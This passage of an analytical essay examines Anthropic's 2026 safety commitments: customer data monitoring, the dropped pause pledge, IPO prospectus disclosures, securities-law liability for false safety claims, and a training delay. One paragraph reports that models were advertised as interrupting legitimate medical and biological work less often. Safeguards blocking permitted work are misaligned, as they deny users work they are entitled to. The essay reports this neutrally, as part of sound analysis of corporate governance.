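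Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that it kept the data because some misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. In that September announcement, it also described a replacement, developed with more than 100 customers, in which customers would store the data on servers they controlled. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic would keep no data from eligible customers who used Fable.

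An early version of the replacement reached customers in November. Anthropic's automated systems still look for signs of cyberattacks and send alerts, but the company cannot read the data behind an alert. After customers pressed for less monitoring and a rival offered it, Anthropic gave up part of a safeguard it had announced three months earlier, though the compromise may prove to be a good one.

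Corporate customers want a supplier that will protect their secrets and not embarrass them. They have less reason to pay for protection against a stranger who uses the same model to attack a power grid. Even if the blog post's claim that governance wins contracts is true, the public may not get much protection, because customers' lawyers read the safety documents with their clients' interests in mind.

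Anthropic also advertised new models in September as less likely to interrupt legitimate work, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer interruptions can mean that safeguards have become more accurate. But customers will usually press for fewer interruptions anyway, because they see every false alarm and none of the attacks that safeguards prevent.

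Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is another case in which keeping a restriction cost money. The company held to limits it had already announced on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its shareholders bore part of the cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

### Funding after the pause pledge

There is no sign that removing its pause pledge in February 2026 made it harder for Anthropic to raise money, as it should have if investors had cared about the pledge. The $380 billion valuation that commentators were using in March cannot show how investors reacted, because it came from a funding round that Anthropic announced in February before it published the new policy. By June the valuation was $965 billion, according to *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). The offering price in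 November implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, including shares not yet issued to staff and others.

The rise in valuation does not show that investors welcomed the change either. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue therefore rose about 2.4 times, while the valuation rose about 2.5 times between February and June. Revenue growth alone could explain nearly all of the rise in valuation. The pledge could have raised or lowered the company's worth to investors by several billion dollars, and the effect would be too small to see in these figures.

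Other news also affected Anthropic's value. In the month Anthropic changed the policy, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Critics tried again as Anthropic was going public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and other signatories published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a statement attacking the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. That evening Anthropic set its offering price above the range it had announced. The timing was poor for changing investors' minds, since most large buyers would already have placed their orders. But the abandoned pledge had been public for nine months, and enough buyers still wanted the shares.

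Most of the investors may never have valued the pledge. If so, they had nothing to punish, and their behaviour is little evidence of how investors would react if a company broke a promise they had paid for.

### What Anthropic told shareholders

A prospectus has to describe the risks of buying the shares, and sellers can be liable for leaving out an important one, so a company has a reason to be franker there than it might be in a blog post. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility" and reminds investors that it is a public benefit corporation.

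Shareholders know that the board may legally give up some profit. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. But it does not promise to give up any specific amount for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs. As he reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that tells investors this will find it hard to explain a long pause to them.

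Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, the Los Angeles Times reports. It says new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The amended prospectus of 2 November contains a more specific warning. Rijo quotes a new passage in which Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which could trigger further safety requirements. The warning gave investors and the public early notice that they could not have got from the policy alone.

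Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press (republished by Boston 25 News) that the incentive for transparency could be as powerful as the mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure. A listed company has to publish regular reports, and analysts will question it about them. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that before the shares go on sale, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, may also ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks.

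More disclosure helps insiders notice when a company retreats from its safety commitments. But analysts will mostly ask about profits, and shareholders will find it hard to complain that the company fell short of its purpose if the prospectus warned them that it might.

### When a false statement becomes costly

Investors who lose money because a company misled them can sue under two main American rules. Under Rule 10b-5, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers false statements in the registration document for a share offering, and investors who use it do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

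Section 11 measures investors' losses from the offering price at most, even if they paid more. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and were trading at about $86 within a week. An investor who bought at the opening and sold then would have lost more than $25 a share but could have recovered nothing under Section 11, because the shares were still trading above the $83 offering price.

A company does not violate either rule merely by breaking a promise. If it says in January that it will pause under some condition and decides in June not to, the January statement was false only if the company did not intend to pause when it made it. Investors can more easily challenge a statement of fact, such as a claim that the company ran every required test before releasing a model. A leader who retreats quietly and lies about it therefore faces much more risk under securities law than one who changes the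 policy in public.

Candid warnings also protect the company. A shareholder who has read that Anthropic can revise its safety policy, and that competitors may influence its decisions, cannot easily claim that the company misled her into thinking the policy was permanent. Congress gave companies a defence for predictions that come with meaningful warnings. That defence does not cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle of their own to prospectuses.

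Warning investors about a risk does not protect a company from their lawsuits if the harm has already occurred. Facebook told investors that somebody might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to continue their case in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the company's appeal in 2024. In 2021 the same appeals court had revived a suit against Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without mentioning a flaw it had found in its social network, Google+. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

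Judges found the allegations in these suits strong enough to proceed, but the suits were about privacy, not AI safety pledges. Courts have had little opportunity to consider a comparable claim against the companies with the most detailed pledges. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only weeks by December 2026, and OpenAI had not listed. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers. The coalition alleged that the developers had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, which is a complaint about dangerous products, not misled investors.

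The privacy cases suggest how a suit over AI safety might succeed. Shareholders could make the argument that worked against Facebook if it emerged that Anthropic had already met its definition of dramatically accelerated progress when it told investors that it "may imminently" do so. There is no evidence that this happened. Shareholders would probably need internal messages or a former employee to prove it, so even investors with a strong legal case depend on what staff are willing to reveal.

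The law also adds little unless investors already care about safety. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have run a test and its share price did not move when the truth came out, investors would have no loss to recover, whereas if the price fell by 10% they might have a very large claim. A suit can add to the financial penalty of a lower share price, but it would not have made investors care about the end of the pause pledge, which they ignored.

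The chief executive may not suffer much even then. The company and its insurers usually pay the settlement, so current shareholders bear much of it. Alphabet's $350 million settlement was about 0.02% of its market value at the time. The accusation of lying might harm the chief executive more, because it gives directors a reason to dismiss him.

### A new promise to shareholders

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. He made no exception for competitors. This promise is stronger than the prospectus as Mowshowitz reads it, but it is hard to enforce because it depends on Amodei's own confidence. A shareholder would have to show that he had private doubts and went ahead anyway.

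Anthropic may already have acted on it. It delayed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and control systems, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). The company also introduced a 14-day period after training in which it will not use a new model to speed up further development.

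Keeping such promises will be expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and The New Republic reports that the company cannot cancel most of its data centre agreements. If it stopped training for six months, it would still have to pay for much of the hardware. These contracts may put more pressure on Amodei to continue than any shareholder could, and that pressure would remain even if every investor wanted him to wait.

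If Anthropic's share price falls during a long delay in releasing a model, investors will be punishing the company for keeping its promise. If it falls after an accident, they may be reacting only to the damage, regardless of any promise. Investors would enforce the promise itself if they turned against Amodei for releasing a profitable model too early, before anything had gone wrong.
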